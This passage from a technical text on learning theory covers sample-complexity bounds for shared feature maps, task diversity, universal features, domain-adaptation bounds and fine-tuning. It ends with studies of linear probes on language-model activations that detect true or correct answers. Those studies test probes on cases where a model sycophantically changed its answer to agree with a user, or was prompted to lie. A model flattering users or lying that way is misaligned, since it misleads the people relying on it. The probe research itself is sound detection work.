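The guarantee covers only the average over tasks. An average error of 1% over 100 tasks could mean that 99 classifiers are perfect and one is always wrong.

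### Baxter's result

Baxter proved a bound of this form for smooth networks in 2000. Suppose the feature map has W weights and k outputs, the weights are bounded, and every unit is Lipschitz. To keep the average gap below ε, it is enough for each task to have on the order of

(k + 1 + W/t) · ln(1/ε) / ε²

examples, apart from a term for the confidence level. The proof covers the feature maps once and the heads once per task, using the composition rule for covers.

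With W = 100,000 and k = 100, the factor in the first bracket is 100,101 for a single task, 201 for 1,000 tasks and 111 for 10,000 tasks. It cannot fall below 101, the number of weights in one head. Extra tasks would not help if there were no feature map to learn, because W would be 0. If the heads were fixed in advance, the factor would be just W/t, and doubling the number of tasks would halve the number of examples needed from each.

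An upper bound alone does not prove that sharing helps, because learning each task separately might need fewer examples than its own upper bound. Baxter therefore also proved a lower bound for threshold networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any algorithm needs on the order of (W/t + k + 1)/ε² examples per task for some set of t tasks. The number of examples needed per task therefore does fall as more tasks share the feature map, but the k + 1 term for each head remains.

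### The VC dimension of the shared class

Aliakbarpour and colleagues showed that for yes/no labels, the VC dimension D of the shared class determines how many examples the tasks need in total. If some φ and some heads label every task perfectly, on the order of D ln(1/ε)/ε examples are enough for an average error of ε. Otherwise, on the order of D/ε² are enough to come within ε of the best possible average error. With D/4 examples or fewer, every algorithm has an average error above 1/8, with probability above 1/8, on some set of tasks that has a perfect solution.

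The dimension D satisfies

max(t·VC(G), VC(G∘Φ)) ≤ D ≤ t·VC(G∘Φ).

For the upper bound, suppose the class shatters more than t·VC(G∘Φ) points. Then at least one task has more than VC(G∘Φ) of them, which is impossible because each task uses only classifiers from G∘Φ. For the lower bound, we can shatter VC(G∘Φ) points by giving them all to one task. We can also pick one φ that reaches every possible feature vector, and give each task VC(G) inputs whose feature vectors G shatters. Because the heads are independent, this shatters t·VC(G) points in total.

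The second construction requires a φ that can output every feature vector. If every φ in Φ were constant, each head would give all the inputs of its task the same label, and D would be at most t no matter how rich G was.

These bounds also rule out any benefit from sharing in some cases. With the nested features and threshold heads from earlier, the composed class has infinite VC dimension even though each head comes from a class of dimension 1, so D is infinite no matter how many tasks there are.

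### Linear features and halfspace heads

For a single linear head on k linear features, the number of features made no difference, because the composed classifier was always a halfspace in the original d coordinates. With several heads, it does matter. For k ≤ d, Aliakbarpour and colleagues find that

- if t ≤ k, D is exactly t(d+1)
- if t > k, D is of order dk + kt.

When there are no more tasks than features, sharing the feature map imposes no restriction. We can choose any halfspace for each task, use its weight vector as one row of the feature matrix, and have the task's head use only that feature. The t tasks are then as hard to learn as t separate problems in d dimensions.

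When there are more tasks than features, the t weight vectors are restricted to a k-dimensional space. Each score is a polynomial of degree 2 in dk + kt + t weights, so counting sign patterns with Warren's theorem gives the upper bound D ≤ 8(dk + kt + t).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 features and 100 tasks, separate learning would have a total dimension of 100 · 1,001 = 100,100. The upper bound for the shared class is only slightly lower, at 88,800. For the lower bound, Aliakbarpour and colleagues use the fact that the first ten tasks alone can shatter 10 · 1,001 = 10,010 points.

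We can raise this lower bound by using the other 90 tasks. The 10,010 points have finitely many labelings, and for each labeling we can choose a feature matrix whose ten rows are linearly independent. We can then give each remaining task 11 inputs whose feature vectors are in general position under all of these matrices, so the task's head can label them in any way. This adds 90 · 11 = 990 points, for a total of 11,000.

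In general, this argument gives dk + kt + t − k², which is the number of weights minus k². We subtract k² because we can replace the features by any invertible linear combination of them and adjust the heads to match. So a reasonable estimate of D is about 11,000, but the proof determines D only up to a factor of eight.

Dividing D by the number of tasks gives the following values.

| Tasks | Lower bound per task | Upper bound per task | Separate learning |
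|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 110 | 888 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 20.9 | 168 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 96 | 1,001 |

At 10,000 tasks, the saving is more than tenfold even by the upper bound.

### When every example has a label for every task

So far, each example has had a label for only one task. When a network has many outputs, each example can instead have a label for every output, such as a photograph with 100 labels for 100 outputs. Shawe-Taylor and Anthony (1991), in *Sample sizes for multiple-output threshold networks*, extended Baum and Haussler's bound to this case. They count an answer as wrong if any of its outputs is wrong.

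To define a VC dimension for such a network, we give each input a target, which is a full list of output values. The network shatters the inputs if, for some choice of targets, its weights can be set to match the target on any subset of the inputs and miss it on all the others. Shawe-Taylor and Anthony prove that this dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), where W is now the number of weights in the whole network and N is the number of units.

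This is the same formula as for one output, and the number of outputs does not appear in it. The proof counts the possible on/off patterns of all the units together, including the outputs, so it makes no difference how many units we treat as outputs.

Adding heads still adds weights and units. With ten threshold features on 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 98,000 for one output and about 183,000 for 100 outputs, so it less than doubles.

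Shawe-Taylor and Anthony explain their result by two effects that cancel. Having 100 labels per photograph might reduce the number of photographs needed by a factor of 100. But to get all 100 outputs right with probability 1−ε, a simple argument requires each output to have an error of at most ε/100, which takes about 100 times as many examples.

The shared class needs a similar total number of examples, each with only one label, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average error over the tasks. Baxter notes that his bound agrees with the known results for multiple-output networks when every example has all its labels. But he argues that face recognition is better described as a potentially infinite collection of separate yes/no tasks. The goal is then to learn features that help distinguish any one face from the others, including faces not among the training tasks.

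### New tasks from the same environment

To study new tasks, Baxter assumes that tasks come from an environment, a probability distribution over tasks. We draw t training tasks from it and n examples from each. A feature map is good if the best head for each task has low error on average over tasks drawn from the environment.

Each training task acts as one example of the environment, so we need enough tasks as well as enough examples per task. For the smooth networks above, Baxter shows that on the order of W ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks are sufficient. For a given accuracy, a new task then needs on the order of k examples, because φ is frozen and only the head remains to be learned.

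The guarantee for new tasks is again an average. If the average error of the best head is 2%, then by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of the tasks can have an error of 20% or more.

The bound probably greatly overstates the number of tasks needed. In an experiment by Baxter and Bartlett, features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, worked well enough to classify about 2,600 others. Baxter could not prove that order W tasks are ever necessary. He suspected that the bound was loose because it does not account for how rich the class of heads is.

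For linear features, Aliakbarpour and colleagues need only on the order of d tasks to learn a feature map with dk weights, if each task has on the order of k ln(1/ε)/ε² examples. Their method keeps the data from all t old tasks. When a new task arrives, it inserts the new sample at a random position among the old ones and learns all t+1 tasks together. All the tasks come from the same environment, so the new one is as hard on average as the others, and the bound on the tasks' average error also bounds its expected error.

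This method has to retrain φ for every new task, so it does not produce a reusable feature map. Aliakbarpour and colleagues also prove a bound for learning a single φ, but it requires on the order of dk²/ε⁴ tasks, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a single φ can match the retraining method.

### Learning features from k+2 examples per task

We can learn a good φ from only a few examples per task if we don't also need accurate heads for the training tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that for linear features and halfspace heads, k+2 examples per task are enough, however small the target error. They assume that some φ in Φ allows a perfect head for every task in the environment.

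With k+1 examples per task, learning φ is impossible in general, because halfspaces in k dimensions can fit any labels on k+1 feature vectors in general position. Almost every candidate φ therefore fits every training task perfectly, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

One more example changes this. With a single feature, a halfspace is a threshold in either direction, so it can fit any labels on two different values, but it cannot fit three values labeled +, −, + in increasing order. We can rule out any candidate φ that puts a task's three examples in such an order. In k dimensions, a 1903 theorem of Kirchberger implies that if no halfspace fits a set of labeled points, then some k+2 of those points cannot be fitted either.

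The learning method picks the φ that minimises the number of training samples that no head can fit. Each task's sample is much too small to estimate how accurate a head would be. We can use it only to check whether some head fits it under each candidate φ, but we can combine these results across many tasks.

The simplest version has one linear feature, b·x, and heads that are thresholds in the increasing direction. Two examples per task are then enough. If they have different labels, a threshold fits them exactly when the positive example has the higher score, that is, when

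b · (x⁺ − x⁻) > 0.

Each such task is therefore one example for learning a halfspace through the origin, and the class of these tests has VC dimension at most d. By standard VC theory, any b that orders every training pair correctly will also order most pairs from new tasks correctly.

A feature that orders most pairs correctly also allows an accurate threshold. Let e be the error of the best threshold on a task, and let p be the probability that two random examples of the task have different labels and the feature orders them incorrectly. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that e² ≤ p.

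Their proof uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive examples above a threshold against the share of negative examples above it, as the threshold varies. The area under this curve is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If a share ρ of the examples is positive and every threshold has error at least e, the curve must stay below a triangle of area e²/(2ρ(1−ρ)) in the top-left corner of the plot. A random positive and a random negative example are therefore in the wrong order with at least this probability. Two random examples have different labels with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), so they have different labels and are in the wrong order with probability at least e².

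The inequality cannot be improved in general, because it holds with equality for an uninformative feature. If half the examples are positive, half of all pairs have different labels, and the feature puts half of those in the wrong order, so p = 1/4. The best threshold has an error of 1/2, and (1/2)² is also 1/4.

An average error of 0.1 therefore requires p to be at most 0.01, and the method needs on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks. For d = 1,000, that is about 230,000 tasks with two examples each, ignoring the constant factor.

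For general heads, the proof treats the tiny sample as a random part of a larger one. If the best head for a poor φ has error e on some task, then probably no head fits all the examples in a sample of size N, where N is on the order of VC(G)·ln(1/e)/e. In that case, the large sample contains at least one set of k+2 examples that no head can fit. A random choice of k+2 examples is that set with probability at least 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k+2 examples from N.

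This probability can be extremely small, so the method may need an enormous number of tasks. The bound is

t = dk² · O(ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2).

For d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁷ tasks, even ignoring the constant and the logarithm. The result identifies the smallest possible sample per task, but it is not a practical method. It also assumes perfect heads. If some labels are noisy, many of the tiny samples may be impossible to fit even with the best φ. Once we have learned φ, a new task still needs on the order of k/ε² examples to train its head.

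### Task diversity

When tasks are drawn at random from an environment, more data per task cannot fully make up for having too few tasks. A 2016 bound by Maurer and others contains a term that shrinks only like 1/√t, where t is the number of tasks, however many examples each task has. Tripuraneni and colleagues report that this rate cannot be improved without further assumptions. But in practice, people often learn features from a few tasks with a lot of data, such as ImageNet.

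Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore assume instead that all tasks have the same input distribution, that their labels depend on one true feature map φ* in Φ, and that the training tasks are diverse enough to reveal φ*. The tasks need not be random.

To define diversity, replace φ* by some other feature map φ and refit all the heads. Let a(φ) be the resulting increase in loss, averaged over the training tasks, and let w(φ) be the largest increase for any new task that we might want to learn. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if

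w(φ) ≤ a(φ)/ν + ε for every φ in Φ.

When ν is large and ε is small, any φ that works well on the training tasks also works well on every new task. When ν is close to 0, a feature map can do well on the training tasks but badly on a new one.

Suppose we learn φ from t tasks with n examples each, then freeze it and train a new head on m fresh examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess loss on the new task is at most

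(1/ν) · √((C(Φ) + t·C(G)) / (nt)) + √(C(G)/m),

plus the ε from the definition. Here C measures the size of a class, for instance by its number of parameters. The first term bounds the loss from imperfect features. It comes from the chain rule for Gaussian complexity, and diversity carries it over from the training tasks to the new one. The second term is the ordinary cost of a head on frozen features.

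With linear features and logistic regression heads, C(G) is of order k. If the training data are plentiful, the excess loss on the new task is of order √(k/m), compared with √(d/m) for learning it alone. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, the new task needs about a hundredth as many examples.

The benefit can disappear if the training tasks use only some of the features. Suppose the true features of a photograph are "fur" and "wings", but every training task depends only on fur. If we replace the wings feature with noise, the training losses don't change, so a(φ) = 0. But the new task of deciding whether the animal is a bird becomes much harder, so w(φ) > 0. No positive ν satisfies the definition with ε = 0, and more examples of the same training tasks would not help.

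For linear heads with weight vectors α₁, …, α_t, we can measure diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices αⱼαⱼᵀ. Up to a constant, this can serve as ν. For example, suppose there are two features, and each head has length 1 and uses only one of them. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 if half the tasks use each feature, but 0.01 if only one task in 100 uses the second feature. In the second case, the first term of the bound is 50 times larger, and we need 2,500 times as many training examples to bring it back down.

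Even with ideal training tasks, 1/ν grows with the number of features, k. If all heads have length 1, the k eigenvalues sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. With ten features, 1/ν is therefore at least 10, up to the same constant.

Diversity is harder to interpret when the heads are not linear. Tripuraneni and colleagues also study heads that can be any increasing function of a single linear feature, with slope at most 1 and values between 0 and 1. They guarantee only ν ≥ 1/t, and only for new heads that are close to weighted averages of the training heads.

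The number of examples per training task matters here too. As t grows, the first term approaches √(C(G)/n)/ν, so the bound is not small when each task has only a handful of examples, even if there are many tasks. The k+2 result shows that small samples can be enough when perfect heads exist, but that argument does not apply to logistic regression because its labels are random.

### Features for any later task

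We can also ask how much information a feature map must keep when we know only what kind of tasks will follow. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026) studies feature maps φ that turn each input x into a string of bits. Suppose every later task is a function from a known class B of yes/no functions. For each f in B, some head must predict f(x) from the bits with error at most ε. The head can be any function of the bits and can depend on f, but φ must be the same for every f.

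The number of bits needed depends on the dual VC dimension d* of B, which here is the largest number of tasks for which the inputs produce every combination of answers. Hu and colleagues prove that 4d* log₂(1/ε) bits are enough for any input distribution when ε ≤ 1/4. The best earlier bound without randomness had an extra factor of d, the ordinary VC dimension of B.

Their feature map comes from a greedy procedure:

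1. Start with an empty list of tasks.
2. Look for a task in B whose answer we cannot predict with error at most ε from the answers to the tasks on the list.
3. Add that task to the list and repeat until no such task remains.

The answers to the listed tasks then determine the features. Writing down all the answers could take thousands of bits, but many combinations never occur, so we can number the ones that do and use that number as the feature.

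To show that the procedure stops, Hu and colleagues track the entropy of the combined answers, which measures in bits how uncertain they are for a random input. If we cannot predict a new task's answer with error at most ε, adding it raises the entropy by more than 2ε bits, because the binary entropy h(p) is at least twice the smaller of p and 1−p. After s additions, the entropy is therefore more than 2εs. But it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of combinations that occur, which Sauer's lemma limits when we swap the roles of inputs and tasks. For s ≥ d*, this gives

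2εs < d* log₂(es/d*).

This inequality fails once s is large enough, so the procedure stops after fewer than (4d*/ε) log₂(1/ε) additions. Putting this number back into Sauer's lemma bounds the length of the features by

d* log₂((4e/ε) log₂(1/ε)) bits, rounded up.

For ε = 0.01, that is about 13 bits for each unit of d*.

Thresholds on the line have d* = 1. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, we can divide that range into 50 intervals of length 0.02 and record which one contains x. Any threshold cuts at most one interval, and the smaller piece has length at most 0.01, so every threshold task has error at most 1%. Fifty intervals need 6 bits, about half of what the general bound allows.

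Halfspaces on 768 features have d* = 768, so 9,845 bits are enough to answer any linear yes/no question about them with 99% accuracy. Storing the 768 features as 32-bit numbers would take 24,576 bits.

The bound can also stay small when there are millions of possible tasks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector inside a language model as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. If at most 50 features are active at once, the tasks "is this feature active?" have d* = 50. Then 641 bits are enough for 99% accuracy on each task, whatever the size of the dictionary. Recording exactly which features are active would take 783 bits for a dictionary of a million features and 1,281 bits for a billion.

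Some classes need on the order of d* log(1/ε) bits, such as the class of all threshold questions about d* independent coordinates. Other classes need fewer. If the inputs are strings of r bits and each task is to output one of those bits, then d* = r, and the r input bits are enough to solve every task without error.

### Learning universal features from data

The greedy procedure requires the input distribution, which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Hu and colleagues give two methods. One keeps the length at order d* log(1/ε) but needs about (1/ε)^(d*+1) inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The other needs only on the order of d log(1/ε)/ε inputs, but its features are up to d times as long.

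Halfspaces in ten dimensions have d = 11 and d* = 10. With ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the first method needs about 10¹¹ inputs and the second about 110. The first method uses the sample to choose both which inputs share a code and the answer for each group of inputs. It needs so many inputs because the number of groups can grow exponentially with d*. It is an open problem whether one method can have both short features and a moderate sample size.

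Short features do not guarantee simple heads. A head here can be a lookup table with a separate answer for every code, and Hu and colleagues point out that a linear head on the same bits may not work.

Their experiments tested whether ordinary training finds similarly compact features. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct inputs with up to ten independent coordinates, without using the later tasks, and then predicted the answer to every threshold question from the reconstruction. The largest error over all the questions fell roughly exponentially with the number of bits per coordinate, as it does when we round each coordinate. Every coordinate of these synthetic inputs mattered to some task, so reconstructing the input and preserving the answers were closely related goals.

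## When test inputs come from a different distribution

Every guarantee so far covers only new inputs from the training distribution P, or new tasks from the training environment, because a sample from P estimates the error under P and no other distribution. This is true even if the feature map φ and the head g stay fixed after training.

Suppose 1% of the training photographs show night scenes and a classifier has a population error of 1%. All its errors could be on night scenes, so someone who takes photographs only at night could see an error of 100%.

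More training data may not reduce the error on test inputs from a different distribution. Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and on the training distribution both always equal the correct label. The head g₁ outputs z₁ and the head g₂ outputs z₂, so both have zero error on that distribution, and they can't be told apart using any amount of training data. If z₁ still equals the label on the test inputs but z₂ always has the opposite sign to the label, then g₁ still has zero error but g₂ is wrong on every input.

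### The domain adaptation bound

Researchers call the distribution of the labelled training data the source, and the distribution on which we use the classifier the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that connects the errors on the two. For a fixed feature map φ and every head g in G, it becomes

target error of g ≤ source error of g + d + λ.

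The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of heads in G, between how often the two heads disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single head in G achieves.

To prove the bound, let g* be the head that achieves λ. Where g is wrong, either g* is wrong too or the two heads disagree, so the target error of g is at most the target error of g* plus the probability that the heads disagree on the target. The probability of disagreement is at most d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the heads can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they do so with probability at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

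In the example with two heads, g₁ and g₂ never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so d = 1. Since g₁ makes no errors on either, λ = 0. The bound on the target error of g₂ is 1, which equals its actual target error.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave an earlier version that used a distance based on how often each single head outputs 1. That distance is too small in general. If both labels are equally common, g₁ and g₂ each output 1 half the time on both the source and the target, so this distance is zero and the older bound would wrongly limit the target error of g₂ to zero.

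### What the complexity of the heads controls

A richer class G offers more heads to choose from, which can lower the source error and λ. But it also contains more pairs of heads whose rate of disagreement might differ between the two distributions, which raises d. If G contains only the two constant heads, d is zero but the heads are useless. If G contains every function, and the source and target features do not overlap, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

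We can estimate d without target labels. We train a classifier to distinguish source feature vectors from an equal number of target feature vectors, using only classifiers that output 1 where two heads in G disagree. If G contains the opposite of each of its heads and the best such classifier has error e, the estimate is 1 − 2e. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two sets perfectly.

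The number of unlabelled inputs needed depends on the VC dimension of these disagreements. By the product rule, this dimension is less than ten times that of G. Ben-David and colleagues use a factor of two, but this does not hold for every class. For example, heads that output 1 exactly on a line in the plane have VC dimension 2. If three of five points lie on one line and no other three are collinear, then for every subset of the five, some two heads disagree on exactly that subset. The disagreements therefore have VC dimension at least 5, which is more than twice that of the heads.

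Even with the factor of two, the estimate needs a lot of data. For linear heads on 200 features, with 500,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues' bound adds about 0.42 for estimation error.

In practice, people usually train one ordinary linear classifier to separate the distributions, which gives a rough estimate of d but not a valid upper bound. The 2006 paper did this for a part-of-speech tagger, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. In the table, the distance is 1 − 2e for the linear classifier.

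| Features | Source training loss | Estimated distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million original features | 0.003 | 0.90 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.11 | 56.1% |
| 200 features from structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.11 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes words by how often they occur with features common to both kinds of text. It had a small distance, a low training loss and the lowest error. The random features had nearly the same distance but lost much of the information about the labels. The original features had a distance close to the maximum, yet their error was only 3.7 points above the lowest, so a large distance does not mean that transfer will fail.

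The term λ is harder to check because it depends on target labels. In ordinary learning, if no head in G suits the task, the training error is high and we notice. Ben-David and colleagues point out that here, some head can fit the source perfectly while every head that does so fails on the target.

A few target labels can therefore be very useful. If we keep 500 labelled target examples out of training, we can use them to estimate a finished classifier's target error to within 0.061 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. We can also train on target labels by minimising α times the target error plus (1−α) times the source error. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1−α)(d + λ).

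### Making the two distributions look alike

The bound suggests learning a φ that makes d small. Domain-adversarial training does this with a second network trained to distinguish source features from target features. Training adjusts φ to make that task as hard as possible while keeping the source error low. The method needs no target labels, but changing φ also changes λ.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this goes completely wrong. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. On the original inputs, a head that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either distribution, so λ = 0 for interval heads.

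Now let φ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so d = 0 for any class of heads. But the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, and they have opposite labels. The labels are opposite at every other feature value too, so any head is wrong on one of the two distributions at each point, and its source and target errors add to 1. The head that outputs 1 above ½ has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The bound remains valid because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

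We cannot detect this from the data available in training. Suppose φ instead sends each target input x to 2 − x and still adds 1 to each source input. The source and target features still match perfectly and the source error is still zero, but the target error is now zero too. We would need target labels to know which feature map to prefer.

Matching the features also causes errors when the labels have different proportions. If the source and target features have the same distribution, a head outputs "dog" equally often on both. If 30% of source photographs and 60% of target photographs show dogs, the head's source and target error rates must add up to at least 0.30. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, but it gives only 0.03 for this example.

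In experiments with three sets of digit images, target accuracy rose quickly during the first few iterations of domain-adversarial training, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The fall fits the theory, since the three sets have different proportions of the ten digits, but the experiments do not rule out other causes.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example, in which matching the features produces a classifier that does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source would have worked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that learned features can predict labels better on the source than on the target.

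### How the complexity of the feature map enters

For a fixed φ, the bound involves only the class of heads, G. But the failure in the example depends on how many feature maps training can choose from. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, added a term for this. They consider two classifiers with the same head g but different feature maps φ and φ′, and compare how often the two disagree on the source and on the target. The new term D is the largest difference over all g in G and all pairs in Φ. Their bound is

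target error ≤ source error + d + D + λ′,

where λ′ is the smallest value, over heads g′ and feature maps φ′, of

2·(source error of g′∘φ) + (source error of g′∘φ′) + (target error of g′∘φ′).

Suppose Φ contains both feature maps that match the source and target distributions in Zhao and colleagues' example. With the threshold at ½, the two resulting classifiers agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so D = 1. The good feature map makes λ′ zero. The danger now appears in D, which we could in principle estimate from unlabelled inputs, instead of in a term that requires target labels.

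In a deep network, both distances depend on where φ ends and the head begins. Moving this boundary towards the output makes the head simpler, so d cannot increase, but it also makes the feature map richer, so D cannot decrease.

Chuang and colleagues tested this with domain-adversarial training on digit images. They added up to 6 layers to the feature network for one pair of datasets and up to 24 for another. As they added layers, target error fell and then rose, ending 19.8% above its lowest point for the first pair and 8.8% above it for the second. Changing the head's complexity had a much weaker effect, and the feature network's depth affected source error much less than target error. When they fixed the total number of layers and changed only where the feature network ended and the head began, target error changed by up to 19.5% for the first pair and 10.4% for the second.

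The original bound gave poor estimates of the actual error. For ordinary digit classifiers, a version of it without λ was off by 0.45 on average, usually by being too high. Chuang and colleagues got within 0.073 by training other classifiers with low source error and well-matched features, then finding the largest disagreement on the target between any of them and the given classifier. This estimate is reliable only if the other classifiers are accurate on the target.

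### Training only the head or the whole network

If pretrained features suit both source and target, changing them to fit the source can lower accuracy on the target. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares training only a linear head, fine-tuning the whole network, and a two-step method that trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything. The experiments used ResNet-50 networks and a vision transformer on ten distribution shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and paintings. Some of the accuracies follow.

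| Test images | Head only | Full fine-tuning | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Changed distribution, average | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet (from sketches to other styles) | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| STL (from CIFAR-10) | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (from CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

Head-only training did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed distributions. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original datasets closely. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poor.

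Kumar and colleagues use an example with linear features to explain the harm. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature x₁ + x₂. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0. If we train only the head, its weight becomes 2 and its predictions are correct for every input.

If the head's weight starts at 0 and everything is trained in very small steps, the head's weight rises to 1.25 and the feature's weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training error is zero. But the training inputs never involve x₂, so the feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, and the final prediction is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. On an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1.25 instead of 2. The two-step method avoids this because the trained head already fits the data, so there is no remaining error and further training doesn't change the features.

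Measurements on real networks agree with this account, but the effect on the features was small. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Even when fine-tuning was stopped at the best point for the target, average target accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

### Linear heads on language-model activations

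A language model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while it reads or writes text. Researchers often use them as frozen features for a small head, called a probe, that recognises some property of the text. Many recent studies train probes to recognise true statements or correct answers and then test them on other kinds of text. Most report the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC does not depend on the probe's threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its threshold is wrong for the new text.

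Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer among factual questions, biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets together did not solve this problem for the seventh. The activations for different tasks formed separate clusters, which suggests a large d. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than separate probes, so λ does not seem to be the main obstacle.

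*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Linear probes trained on one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) scored above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and on cases where the prompt asked for dishonesty, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each.

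In the bound's terms, a good joint head exists, but training on one kind of text does not find it. Azizian and colleagues' failure to transfer from six datasets to a seventh does not contradict this, because Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe with labels from every kind of text they tested it on.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from the correlation between its scores on the test text and those of a second probe trained on that kind of text. This is not very surprising, because the second probe is nearly always right on that text, so a probe that agrees with it must be too. Computing the correlation requires target labels, so it can't be used to predict transfer before those labels are available.

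Sometimes a probe fails because it has learned the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared published probes with classifiers that saw only the words and letters of each statement. One such classifier was 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another, but it got every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the head g₂ does when its feature reverses. Probes trained on the "larger than" statements were 7% and 55% accurate on the "smaller than" ones, for two sizes of Llama-2.

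Training on both kinds of statement removes this shortcut. The resulting probes scored 97% on a different task, judging translations from Spanish, while the wording classifier scored 49%. The extra training data helped because, with it included, a head that uses the shortcut does poorly on the source distribution.

M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, built a similar correction into the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Every answer type appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer alone could not predict the label. They trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives the AUROC for linear and small neural-network heads trained on these balanced labels,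 and for neural-network heads trained in the usual way to predict whether the answer was correct.

| Model | Test set | Linear, balanced | Neural, balanced | Neural, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
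| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Balanced labels improved transfer in five of six cases, even for the two models where they lowered the score on TriviaQA itself. The usual probes also read the activations at a different word, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels.

The richer head also transferred better in five of six cases. The bound alone would not have predicted this, because a richer G can only increase d, though it can also lower the source error and λ. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which predicts learners' language proficiency from their writing, likewise found that linear probes on one model's later layers transferred especially badly.

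Bhandari and colleagues also reduced Gemma's 2,304 features to the directions in which they varied most on TriviaQA. With 64 directions, the neural head kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on PopQA. Reducing features according to how they vary on the source data can therefore remove information that is necessary on the target.

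For some text, a new head may not be enough. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added spelling mistakes to statements, changed their word order or translated them, and then trained new probes on the altered text. They tested ten models with more than 2,000 probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear and neural-network probes both scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but their scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Since these probes were trained with labels from the altered text, d cannot explain their lower scores. The drop suggests that λ is larger for this text, in which case lowering the error requires a different feature map.

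## What the bounds say about networks in use

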